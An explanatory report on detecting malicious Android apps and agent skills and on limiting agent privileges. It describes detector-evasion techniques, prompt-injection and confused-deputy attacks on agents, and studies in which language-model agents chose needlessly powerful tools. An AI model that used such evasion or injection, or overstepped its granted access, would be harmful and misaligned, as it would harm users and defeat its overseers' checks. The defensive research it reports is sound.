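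Interruptions also add up within a single task. If a harmless task takes 50 calls and the errors are independent, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a 39% chance of interrupting it at least once. With a 6.3% false-positive rate, the chance is 96%.

Errors on tool calls would not be independent. An agent that reads the same settings file every morning would probably trigger the same false alarm every morning. The company could therefore investigate one call and approve all those like it, which would leave far fewer distinct alarms than the table suggests. Similarly, in 2018 Google had Android stop warning users about an app once they had installed it despite a warning. Google said constant warnings would make its protection more annoying than useful. But a mistaken approval also silences later warnings that would have been correct.

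### What ranking and a second review change

If the detector produces a score, a marketplace's reviewers can start with the highest-scoring alarms and stop when they run out of time. In the example with 100,000 skills and a base rate of 0.16%, suppose the 500 highest-scoring alarms include 100 of the 149 correct ones. Reviewers who read only those 500 would find one malicious skill in every five they read, instead of one in 43. They would also leave 49 detected malicious skills unread, so recall would fall from 93% to about 63%.

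Ranking helps only if malicious skills score higher than the benign skills that trigger alarms. Legitimate security tools use many of the same commands as an attack, so they may rank just as high.

A second detector can also reduce the number of alarms. Suppose it examines only the 6,439 skills the first one flagged, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It would flag 134 of the 149 malicious skills and 314 of the 6,290 benign ones, raising precision from 2% to 30%. Combined recall would be about 84%, because each detector misses some attacks.

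The gain from a second detector depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both tend to flag any skill that reads a password and uses the network, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. Running the skill in a sandbox will therefore probably help more than analyzing the same files a second time.

The search by Liu and colleagues shows the effect on real skills. Only 3.7% of the skills that their static filter selected were confirmed cases. The sandbox stage raised the share to 21% and cut the number of skills the two reviewers had to read from 4,287 to 762. The researchers calculate that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's rule-based scanner would have been correct on this collection.

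The two-stage system in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* used a stricter threshold, one that produced no false alarms on its calibration data. It then scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. People reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious, or 59% if offensive security tools are included. The paper reports a precision of 83%, which doesn't follow from either count. If the 359 were all the skills it flagged, its false-positive rate was only about 0.17%, but most of its alarms were still false if offensive security tools don't count as malicious. The strict threshold may also have missed many attacks, but nobody knows how many because the reviewers read only flagged skills.

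Two stages may not be enough for tool calls. Adding the second detector from the example above would reduce the invented company's false alarms from 6,299 to about 315 a day, alongside eight correct ones. For only ten false alarms a day, the second detector could wrongly confirm only about one in 630 of the benign calls it received.

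## What can an attacker hide from static features?

An attacker can hide much of an app's code from static features, and can often offset the features that remain by adding harmless ones. Declared permissions are the hardest Android features to hide, because an app can't use a permission it doesn't declare. Agent skills can use permissions they don't declare. An attacker can also write a skill's harmful behaviour as ordinary instructions, or supply it after a reviewer has approved the skill.

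The error rates in the previous sections mostly come from malware whose developers had not tried to evade the detector being tested. Once a marketplace relies on a detector, attackers have a reason to try, and recall can fall well below the published figure.

### Changing a feature vector or a working app

An attacker who knows Drebin's weights can calculate which positions in an app's feature vector to change so that the score drops below the threshold. Researchers call this a feature-space attack. It produces a changed vector but no working app. A problem-space attack produces a modified app that still runs and does harm but scores below the threshold.

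Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. Let φ be the program that converts an app z into a vector x. An attacker wants to change the vector by δ, but no general method runs φ backwards, from a desired vector to a working app. The attacker has to modify the app with some transformation T and see what vector results:

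φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term, η, contains side-effect features. For example, a new function call may need supporting code, which may contain further calls and addresses. These features can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate all of them in advance.

The modified app also has to keep its harmful function, look plausible to a human inspector, and survive clean-up steps such as removing unused code. Some feature vectors that fool the classifier may not correspond to any such app. A high success rate in feature space therefore shows a weakness in the classifier, but not how many working apps could exploit it.

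Adding features is usually easier than removing them. As Demontis and colleagues explain, an extra permission in the manifest doesn't affect what the app already does, and extra calls or addresses can be placed in code that never runs. But malware that sends text messages can't drop the permission to send them. Hiding a function call requires changing code that does run, where a small mistake can crash the app. The replacement code may also contain suspicious features.

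Defenders can make it harder for attackers to add features by ignoring permissions that the app never uses and code that it never reaches. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* points out that attackers then have to alter code that runs. This filter has limits too, because static analysis can't always determine whether code will run.

### Obfuscation, reflection and later code

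Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse. Legitimate developers use it to protect their work from copying. Reflection, which lets a program call functions by name, can serve the same purpose. The next table shows how these techniques affect Drebin's feature sets.

| Technique | Features it hides | Features that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the developer's own code | Some component names | Permissions, system calls and addresses |
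| Encrypting text strings | Network addresses | The manifest and API calls |
| Reflection | API calls, if the author also encrypts the function names | The manifest; API calls, if the names stay readable |
| Encrypting whole classes of code | Many restricted and suspicious API calls, and the used permissions derived from them | The manifest and the code that starts the app |
| Loading code while the app runs | All four code-based sets, for the loaded code | The manifest and the calls that load the code |

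Demontis and colleagues used DexGuard, a commercial obfuscator, to test the first four techniques, alone and in combination, on about 1,500 malicious apps. Drebin still detected at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate in every test. Encrypting whole classes reduced detection the most, but it left the manifest almost intact.

This result is probably optimistic. DexGuard's makers designed it to protect legitimate apps, so it leaves many useful features in place. For instance, its version of reflection keeps the names of system functions readable. Some of the malware was also in Drebin's training data. *VOLTRON* (2025) tested a different static detector and found that string encryption and reflection reduced detection more than the other techniques.

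A classifier could treat obfuscation itself as a warning sign, but reflection alone is a poor one. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (2018) found it about equally often in benign apps and malware. In malware, however, most of the names passed to reflective calls came from decryption functions, so reflection combined with decryption is a more informative sign than reflection alone. Analysts can also undo some of the concealment. *Demystifying security and compatibility issues in Android Apps* (2023) used the DroidRA tool to turn reflective calls in 1,166 apps into ordinary ones.

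Code that an app downloads after installation is harder to detect because it isn't in the package. A static detector can at most detect the calls that load it and send the app to a sandbox for testing. Android still restricts the downloaded code to the permissions the app holds. But relying on the manifest alone would be a poor solution, because a classifier that Demontis and colleagues trained only on manifest features performed significantly worse even without an attack.

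### Why large weights are fragile

In the earlier FakeInstaller example, an app scored 3.55 against an invented threshold of 2. An attacker has to lower the score by 1.55 to get the app past the classifier. If one harmless feature has a weight of −1.6, adding that feature is enough. If no weight is larger than 0.5 in either direction, the attacker needs at least four changes, because three can lower the score by at most 1.5.

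In general, if w_max is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, the number of changes k must satisfy:

k ≥ (f(x) − t) / w_max

A model that relies on a few large weights can be accurate on ordinary malware but still easy to evade. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, the largest weight in the standard Drebin model averaged about 2.5.

A feature can lower a score even if it looks suspicious to a person. The simulated attack often added a permission to use stored credentials and a function that reads the text of messages. Both were rare in the malware of the time, so the model had learned to associate them with benign apps.

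### Bounding the weights

Demontis and colleagues proposed a defence called Sec-SVM. It minimises the same quantity as Drebin's original SVM but adds a limit to every weight:

lower bound ≤ wₛ ≤ upper bound, for every feature s

Bounds on the feature weights force the learning algorithm to spread the evidence over more features. The researchers chose the bounds by testing several values and weighing ordinary accuracy against accuracy under a simulated attack. In the resulting model, the largest weight averaged 0.5.

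They then simulated an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, the original model's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after 15. The paper calls this about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5.

Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the original in these tests. The gap was much larger in later experiments by Pierazzi and colleagues on apps from 2017 and 2018, where the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). They had chosen the bound so that AUC would fall by no more than 2%, but AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can fall only slightly even when detection drops sharply at the threshold in use.

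Bounded weights also make short explanations less useful, since each verdict depends on more features. And bounding the weights can't help once an attacker has changed enough features to make a malicious app's vector almost identical to a benign app's. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the weakness then lies in the features themselves, and that no learning algorithm can separate malicious apps from benign ones well.

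A stricter option forbids negative weights, so adding a feature can never lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test of this on Windows malware, in which detection fell by 13% on average and false alarms were frequent. In Drebin, negative weights also correct for overlapping signs of malice, so removing them would probably cause similar problems.

### Attacks that rebuild the app

In *Android HIV*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) were among the first to automate changes to an app's compiled code as well as its manifest. They trained a neural network as a stand-in for the detector, found changes that fooled the network, and applied them to real malware. The changes usually fooled the actual detector too. Detection rates fell from 97% to 1% for Drebin and from 96% to 1% for MaMaDroid, which is based on sequences of function calls.

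Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of code from benign apps into malware, in places where the code would never run. This avoids obfuscation, which can itself lead a scanner to flag an app. Every modified app they built evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, usually after less than two minutes of processing. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but one piece of copied code can add many at once, so the extra work was small. A count of changed features can therefore overstate how much protection Sec-SVM's bounded weights provide.

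The 100% success rate excluded apps that caused errors in the copying software. The researchers also checked the finished apps only by installing and starting them, which doesn't show that the harmful functions still worked.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reran the attack with the original code on 100 malicious apps. The code produced only four modified apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and all four crashed when run. After the researchers repaired the code, the attack evaded both classifiers every time. The paper compares it with a new attack that makes small insertions and hides selected features. To check that an app still worked, the researchers ran the original and modified versions on a phone and compared the system functions each called.

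| Average result | New attack | Repaired 2019 attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Features changed to evade Drebin | 1.0 | 20.7 |
| Features changed to evade Sec-SVM | 6.2 | 26.6 |
| Parts of the app changed | 8.6 | 913.5 |
| Increase in file size | 0.17% | 23.87% |
| Apps that behaved as before | 46 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the last figure.) The new attack also evaded both classifiers every time. Of its four failures, two were apps that broke even when the researchers repackaged them unchanged, and two were apps whose function calls they could not fully record.

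Earlier studies therefore exaggerated how reliably their attacks worked, but the new attack still evaded Drebin with a single change on average. This attacker knew the classifier's weights, which a marketplace can keep secret. Secrecy offers limited protection, however, because the modifications also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

### A language model as the attacker

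*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) tested whether language models could choose which features to add without knowing the classifier's weights or training data. One model proposed a feature to add to a malicious app. A second model judged the new feature list and, if it still looked malicious, explained why. The first model used this explanation to choose its next change. When the second model judged the list benign, the researchers passed it to the real classifier.

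The best pairing evaded detection for 97.1% of the malware that the linear SVM had originally detected. It did about as well against a neural network (97.5%) and a method that combines many decision trees (96.7%). It needed about three attempts per app. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the leading models.

These are feature-space results, meaning the researchers changed feature vectors and didn't rebuild the apps. The attack only added features, which is a realistic restriction, but making the same changes in a real app could have side effects that spoil some of the attacks. The 97.1% therefore isn't directly comparable with results on working apps.

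As a defence, the researchers used adversarial training, adding 200 modified samples with the correct label to the training data and retraining the classifiers. The attack's success rate against the SVM fell by an average of 31%. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points, but more than 60% of the attacks would still succeed either way. The training examples came from the same pairs of language models as the test attacks, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

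### What carries over to agent skills

The Android techniques also work on skills and MCP servers. A script can encrypt an address, choose a function by name or download more code. An attacker can also add harmless files and ordinary-looking calls to lower a linear classifier's score.

Declared permissions are the hardest features to remove from an Android app but among the easiest to remove from a skill, because a skill works without declaring its access. An attacker can also add text to a skill more easily, since it doesn't have to pass Android's code checks, although the extra text could still confuse the agent.

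### Harm written as ordinary instructions

A skill's instructions can ask an agent to do something harmful without containing any code. Li and colleagues' survey of threats to skills cites experiments in which three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent. A skill's author can also word the same request in countless ways, so rewording disguises instructions much like obfuscation disguises code, and it takes almost no effort.

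The harmful text may even be in the skill's description, which the agent loads at startup, so it can affect an agent that never uses the skill. A reviewer who reads the main instructions closely but skims the description could miss it.

Static features still capture any commands, file paths and web addresses that the instructions mention. They capture almost nothing if the text only asks the agent to mislead the user or favour a certain product. In the detector tests, a language model found many of the attacks that rules missed, but the skill may also contain text meant to influence the model that reviews it. A trial run in a sandbox can provide separate evidence if the test task triggers the harmful instruction.

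### Content that changes after review

In June 2026, researchers at Air Security demonstrated how a skill can pass review and become harmful later. According to Li and colleagues, the skill's files contained nothing malicious, but they included an instruction to consult a web page that the researchers controlled. None of the scanners they tried flagged the skill. After it had passed review and attracted users, the researchers changed the page, which gave them control of more than 26,000 agents.

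A static feature could still have recorded the link and the instruction to follow it. But the same group found untrusted outside sources of instructions in 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%). By the calculation used earlier, such a link can multiply the odds of malice by at most about eight, so it is a better reason to examine what the skill fetches than to reject the skill.

Updates to the skill itself cause a similar problem, because the user's approval normally carries over to the new version. Li and colleagues suggest tying approval to a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files' contents. Any edit would change the hash and could trigger a new review. To avoid constant prompts, the agent program could ask again only after a significant change.

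A hash of the skill's files would not have stopped the Air Security attack, because only the outside page changed. A marketplace could instead require authors to include such pages in the package, or store an approved copy for the agent to use. Pinning software dependencies to exact versions closes the same gap for code. For information that has to be current, such as a news page, the agent program needs to treat the text as data and check any action that follows from it.

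### Behaviour spread over several parts

An attacker can split an attack into parts that look harmless separately. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill that claims to diagnose connection problems. Its instructions ask for a bundle of diagnostic information, a configuration file adds cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads it. To a scanner that judges each file separately, this looks like a routine support task. Drebin-style features from the whole package would include both the credentials and the upload, but not the link between them.

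MalSkills builds a graph of sensitive operations and the data passed between them, then uses rules and a language model to look for harmful chains. On 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, it found 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner, which also used a language model, found slightly more of the malicious skills but flagged 23% of the benign ones. Most of the attacks MalSkills missed relied on documentation, for example by sending users to an outside download.

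The researchers also ran the program on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and people confirmed 400 of them (65%) as malicious. This precision is far higher than the previous section's estimates for other detectors. At the benchmark's 5% false-positive rate, the program would have raised about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. The difference may be because the popular benign skills in the benchmark were unusually difficult, or because the large scan used stricter criteria. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the program missed.

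MalSkills examines one skill at a time. An attacker could split an attack between skills, so that one collects private data into a file and another uploads the file as part of its normal function. No published study appears to have measured how often this works or how well detectors find it.

A static check could combine the features of all the skills a user has installed, but its warnings would soon become uninformative as the user installed more. In the collection of 6,309 skills described earlier, 13% had credential access, 31% had network access and 6.3% had both. If a user installed ten skills at random from a large marketplace with the same shares, the set would have about a 74% chance of including both kinds of access, so most such users would see a warning for that pair.

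Tracking the data while the agent works would be more precise. The agent program could mark a file that contains credentials and keep the mark when another skill opens or copies the file. Uploading a marked file would then need approval, whichever skill requested the upload.

Skills can also affect each other through the standing instruction files that many agents read at startup. A skill that edits one of these files can change the agent's behaviour in later sessions, even after the user removes the skill. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring the files for unauthorised changes or making them read-only unless the user confirms an edit. Few legitimate skills need to change these files, so neither measure requires anyone to recognise the harmful text.

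### Theft through a legitimate service

An attacker can also send stolen data through a service that the tool needs for its normal work. A skill that backs up code has to read the code and upload it. If it uploads the code to the attacker's account on the same service, the permissions, function calls and web address can all match those of a legitimate backup.

Li and colleagues report a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill presented as a testing tool copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server. The theft took four interactions with the user, and the agent's audit log remained empty. A more detailed log might not have revealed it, because coding agents normally read project files and use the network.

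Static features still show that the tool can read private files and contact the service. A fixed account name or email address in the tool's files could also be a feature, but an attacker can leave it out and supply it later. AgentBound's sandbox has the same limitation if it checks only the web address, because the user has approved that address.

A check made when data is sent can use details that are missing from the package. For a backup, it could compare the receiving account with the user's own, and the selected files with those the user asked to save. The user or the service has to supply these rules, because a malicious author could declare the attacker's account as the intended destination.

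## Can a check at installation tell when an agent oversteps its task?

A check at installation can show what a tool can do, but it can't tell whether an agent will overstep its task, because the user hasn't set the task yet. At best, it can list in advance which requests would justify an action. A separate check then has to compare each real request with that list.

An Android app's code largely fixes what the app can do. If no path in the code leads from the contact list to the network, the app won't upload contacts. An agent has no fixed paths because its model chooses each tool at run time, and it may combine tools in ways their authors didn't plan. The same permission can be proper for one request and excessive for the next.

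*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. With a broad access token, the agent has about 40 tools for any repository open to the user, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would suit this task, but not a later request to fix a failing build, which requires the agent to write code. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires, but an agent's job changes with every request.

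### The confused deputy

Broad access is most dangerous when someone other than the user can influence the agent. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) described an early case at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

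A check at installation would have found nothing wrong with the compiler, which wasn't malicious and had a good reason to hold its permission. The problem arose because the compiler used its own authority when acting for the user, and nothing in the system tied the permission to its intended purpose.

Prompt injection can make an agent a confused deputy in the same way. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite an attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user's token allowed every step. Tymshare's compiler could distinguish a file name from a command, but a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text in the same context.

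### A definition that depends on the request

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines over-privilege separately for each request. One example is a real skill called deep-work, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. If a user asks for the last seven days, the skill needs to read its local records and draw the chart. But it also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history.

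Sending a report isn't always excessive, since another user might ask the agent to share it. Under the definition, action a is over-privileged for request p if it is sensitive and fails at least one of two tests:

over-privileged(a, p) = sensitive(a) AND (NOT authorised(a, p) OR unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is authorised if its operation, data, destination and side effects fall within what the user's request covers. It is unnecessary if the agent could complete the task without it. A necessary action can still be over-privileged, because the user may not have authorised it.

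Necessary permissions are hard to define. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, with no standard rule for choosing between them. For instance, an agent might deliver a report by email or through a shared folder. It needs permission for one of these, but either would be enough.

### Removing an action and running the task again

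SkillScope applies the definition in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of the skill's written instructions and the operations in its scripts. The connections show the order of actions, the conditions on them, the data they pass on and the scripts that the instructions call.
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose and keeps those that may not fit.
3. For each suspicious action, the program finds the paths through the graph that reach it. A model writes a user request for each path, with small test files if necessary.
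4. The program runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once unchanged and once without the suspicious action. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged.

| Method | Over-privileged skills found (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) |
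|---|---:|---:|
| SkillScope | 95 | 6 |
| SkillScope without running the skills | 82 | 25 |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 |
| Cisco's scanner | 81 | 26 |

The last two tools were at a disadvantage because they look for malicious skills. The second row is more informative. When a model judged from the files alone whether an action was necessary, false alarms rose from 6 to 25, so seeing what happens without the action greatly reduces false alarms.

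SkillScope's results were somewhat weaker for individual requests. It identified 472 of the 507 cases in which an action was excessive for the request, but it also flagged 33 of the 230 legitimate cases (14%).

The researchers then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 (9.6%). Reviewers checked a sample of these and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. They didn't check the skills SkillScope had passed, so the number it missed is unknown. In 5,092 of the 6,590, the excess came only from the written instructions, so a scanner that reads only code would have missed it.

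A marketplace could run all four steps before anyone installs the skill, which makes SkillScope the closest thing to an installation check that considers the task. But a model derives the test requests from the skill's structure, so they can't cover everything users will ask or account for which other tools their agents will have.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only under a stated condition, such as a request to share the report. In the test, this reduced cases of over-privileged action from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all the legitimate tasks. However, the condition is usually a sentence in SKILL.md that the agent's model has to apply to each request. In some of the remaining cases, the agent missed the condition among the surrounding text. An attacker who can steer the agent with injected text might also cause it to treat the condition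 as met.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent can also overstep its task with no attacker and no malicious tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools that can each complete it, three of which have more power than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, skipping the usual checks.

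The ordinary tools return temporary errors at first, for example because a service is down for maintenance. The agent has five turns to try again, switch tools or stop. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but less than 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors often triggered this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

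Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. For Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training on tool choice directly worked better, reducing the rate of over-privileged choices for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

A check at installation has nothing to detect in these scenarios because the powerful tools have accurate descriptions and legitimate uses, and the agent has permission to use them. The percentages don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the test always offers a needlessly powerful alternative and makes the ordinary tools fail. The tested models are also older than today's leading ones.

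### Temporary access at a price

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent's access grows and shrinks with its work. The agent starts with a small baseline of access. It can request more within limits its owner sets, but each grant expires. While the agent holds extra access, it uses up a budget that refills slowly. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all access above the baseline.

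The cost per minute is

cost = s · Σ (h · w), summed over the extra permissions held

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination already present. The main forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. With one part present, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

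Suppose the agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input. Reading the code of a public repository then uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write there supplies a second part of the combination and raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent therefore has a reason to read first and ask for write access only when it has a fix ready.

In the researchers' simulated attack, an injected instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository after another, and the agent gets access to eight before the budget runs out. The system records that the session has handled private data, so it refuses every attempt to publish, even after the agent has lost access to those repositories. This rule directly addresses the confused deputy problem because it depends on the combination of access instead of each call separately.

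The same rule would block a user from moving private code into a public repository unless the owner approves an exception. The protection works only if all of the agent's access goes through the system that issues the leases. The simulation illustrates the arithmetic, and nobody has yet tested the full design on working agents.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested one part of it, the idea that agents will choose less access if they can see its cost. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they repeated the 544 scenarios with eight models. In some runs they added a label to each tool description giving the tool's level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In others they told the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry ordinary tools first. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most at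 completing tasks without a powerful tool.

| What the agent received | Powerful tool used before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the agent mostly tried the ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. The original study's measure, shown in the first column, doesn't count these cases, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Without labels or instructions, for example, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of the scenarios.

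The labels in this experiment carried no penalty. An enforced budget might change behaviour more, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Learning permissions from a skill's steps

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tries to set the right limits on tool and file access before work starts. It concerns agents that hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and must decide what each one may use. Records of earlier jobs are poor training data for this decision because they may show that a subagent opened five files, but not that it needed only one.

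A skill's instructions often provide the missing information, because they describe the steps of a job and what each step requires. The researchers had a language model turn skills into concrete tasks, each with a written procedure that listed the tools and files for every step. An agent carried out the tasks and gave its subagents access according to the procedure. A model checked the 4,413 runs, and the researchers kept 2,871. They then removed the procedures and trained smaller models on these runs, so the models had to learn to infer the permissions from the task.

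Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's precision rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tool permissions and from 35.4% to 59.5% for file permissions. Precision measures how closely the access granted was limited to what the subagent needed. Task completion also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, so the model didn't gain precision simply by withholding access. It still granted a good deal of unnecessary file access.

The approach works only if the skill's procedure is benign. If a malicious skill lists "upload the credentials" as a step, a model that derives permissions from that step will grant the access the attacker needs.

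### Comparing granted tools with tools called

Declared and used permissions can also be compared for each task an agent performs, using its logs. Any tool the agent may use but doesn't call is unused access. The agent oversteps when it calls a tool the task doesn't need.

G and C are easy to record. *TraceAegis* (2025), a system that looks for abnormal agent behaviour, needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can collect. P is difficult to record because a log of what the agent used doesn't show what it needed.

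G \ C is most useful when measured over a long period. A tool unused in one task may be essential in the next, but one unused for months is a good candidate for removal. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

A company could look for overstepping by scoring how unusual a combination of tools is for a type of task. Suppose an office agent can read invoices, contacts and payroll records, and can send email. A user asks it to summarize unpaid invoices, and it reads the invoices and contacts, then sends an email. If a fraction q of earlier tasks of this type used both contacts and email, the score could be log₂(1/q), which is higher for rarer combinations.

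| Request | Earlier tasks of this type | Tasks that used contacts and email | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarise unpaid invoices | 1,000 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Remind customers who have not paid | 400 | 380 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 6, the company would investigate the summary but not the reminder, although the agent has the same permissions and makes the same types of call in both tasks. The score can also lead the company to investigate a legitimate task or miss an attack. If the user had asked the agent to email the summary to a colleague, the task would still score 9.0. If an attacker changed the recipient of a reminder, it would still score 0.07.

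The evidence favours comparing an agent's tool calls with the user's request over looking for unusual behaviour. Shavit (2026) tested both methods in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. In the first, a language model reads the request and the list of available tools, then writes a plan of the tools the task should need before the agent reads any outside content. An injected instruction therefore can't add a tool to the plan. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. Shavit applied this check to logged attacks on an older agent based on GPT-4o in 76 tasks.

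| Check | Attacks that would still succeed | Legitimate tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Planned tools only | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Planned tools and limits on their inputs | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| All checks, including the order of calls | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. The stricter checks stopped more attacks but caused many more false alarms, partly because a plan written in advance omits some of what a legitimate task needs. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data reduced the number of flags without letting more harmful actions through, because nearly every attack had to write or send something.

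For the second method, Shavit built detectors that learn an agent's or user's habits from the tools called, the variety of inputs and the timing. At a 5% false-positive rate, the plan check detected 76% of the calls an attacker had injected, while the behavioural detectors detected between 7% and 12%. The behavioural detectors didn't score pairs of tools by type of task, so their results are only indirect evidence about the office example. At the company described earlier, which has 100,000 calls a day, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms daily.

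The ranking reversed when a different person took over the session. The plan check did no better than chance, because the intruder's requests produced plans that matched the intruder's calls. The best behavioural detector found 24% of these calls.

Replaying logs probably makes the plan check look safer than it is, since a blocked agent might find another route. Shavit also tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but none of the 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the test could not measure whether a defence helped.

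*Ajar* (2026) tests a defence on calls the agent could have made but didn't, and labels each by whether the task needs it. The defence should refuse an unnecessary call even if it is harmless. Ordinary logs can't provide this test, because a log can be clean simply because the agent never tried the unnecessary calls the defence would have allowed.

### When people set the limits

Experience with Android suggests that users often don't check whether an action goes too far, even though they know what they asked for. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory, when Android showed all of an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Still, a fifth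 of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected against an agent's overreach if they write general rules for it. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

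One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
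|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either alternative. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points compared with approving every action and 14.5 points compared with the model's review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomized one.

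Most participants used the rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The reviewing model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so automation doesn't explain the other groups' better results.

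It is unclear why people who set their own rules approved more. Those who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, so the people who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. Setting rules may also have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

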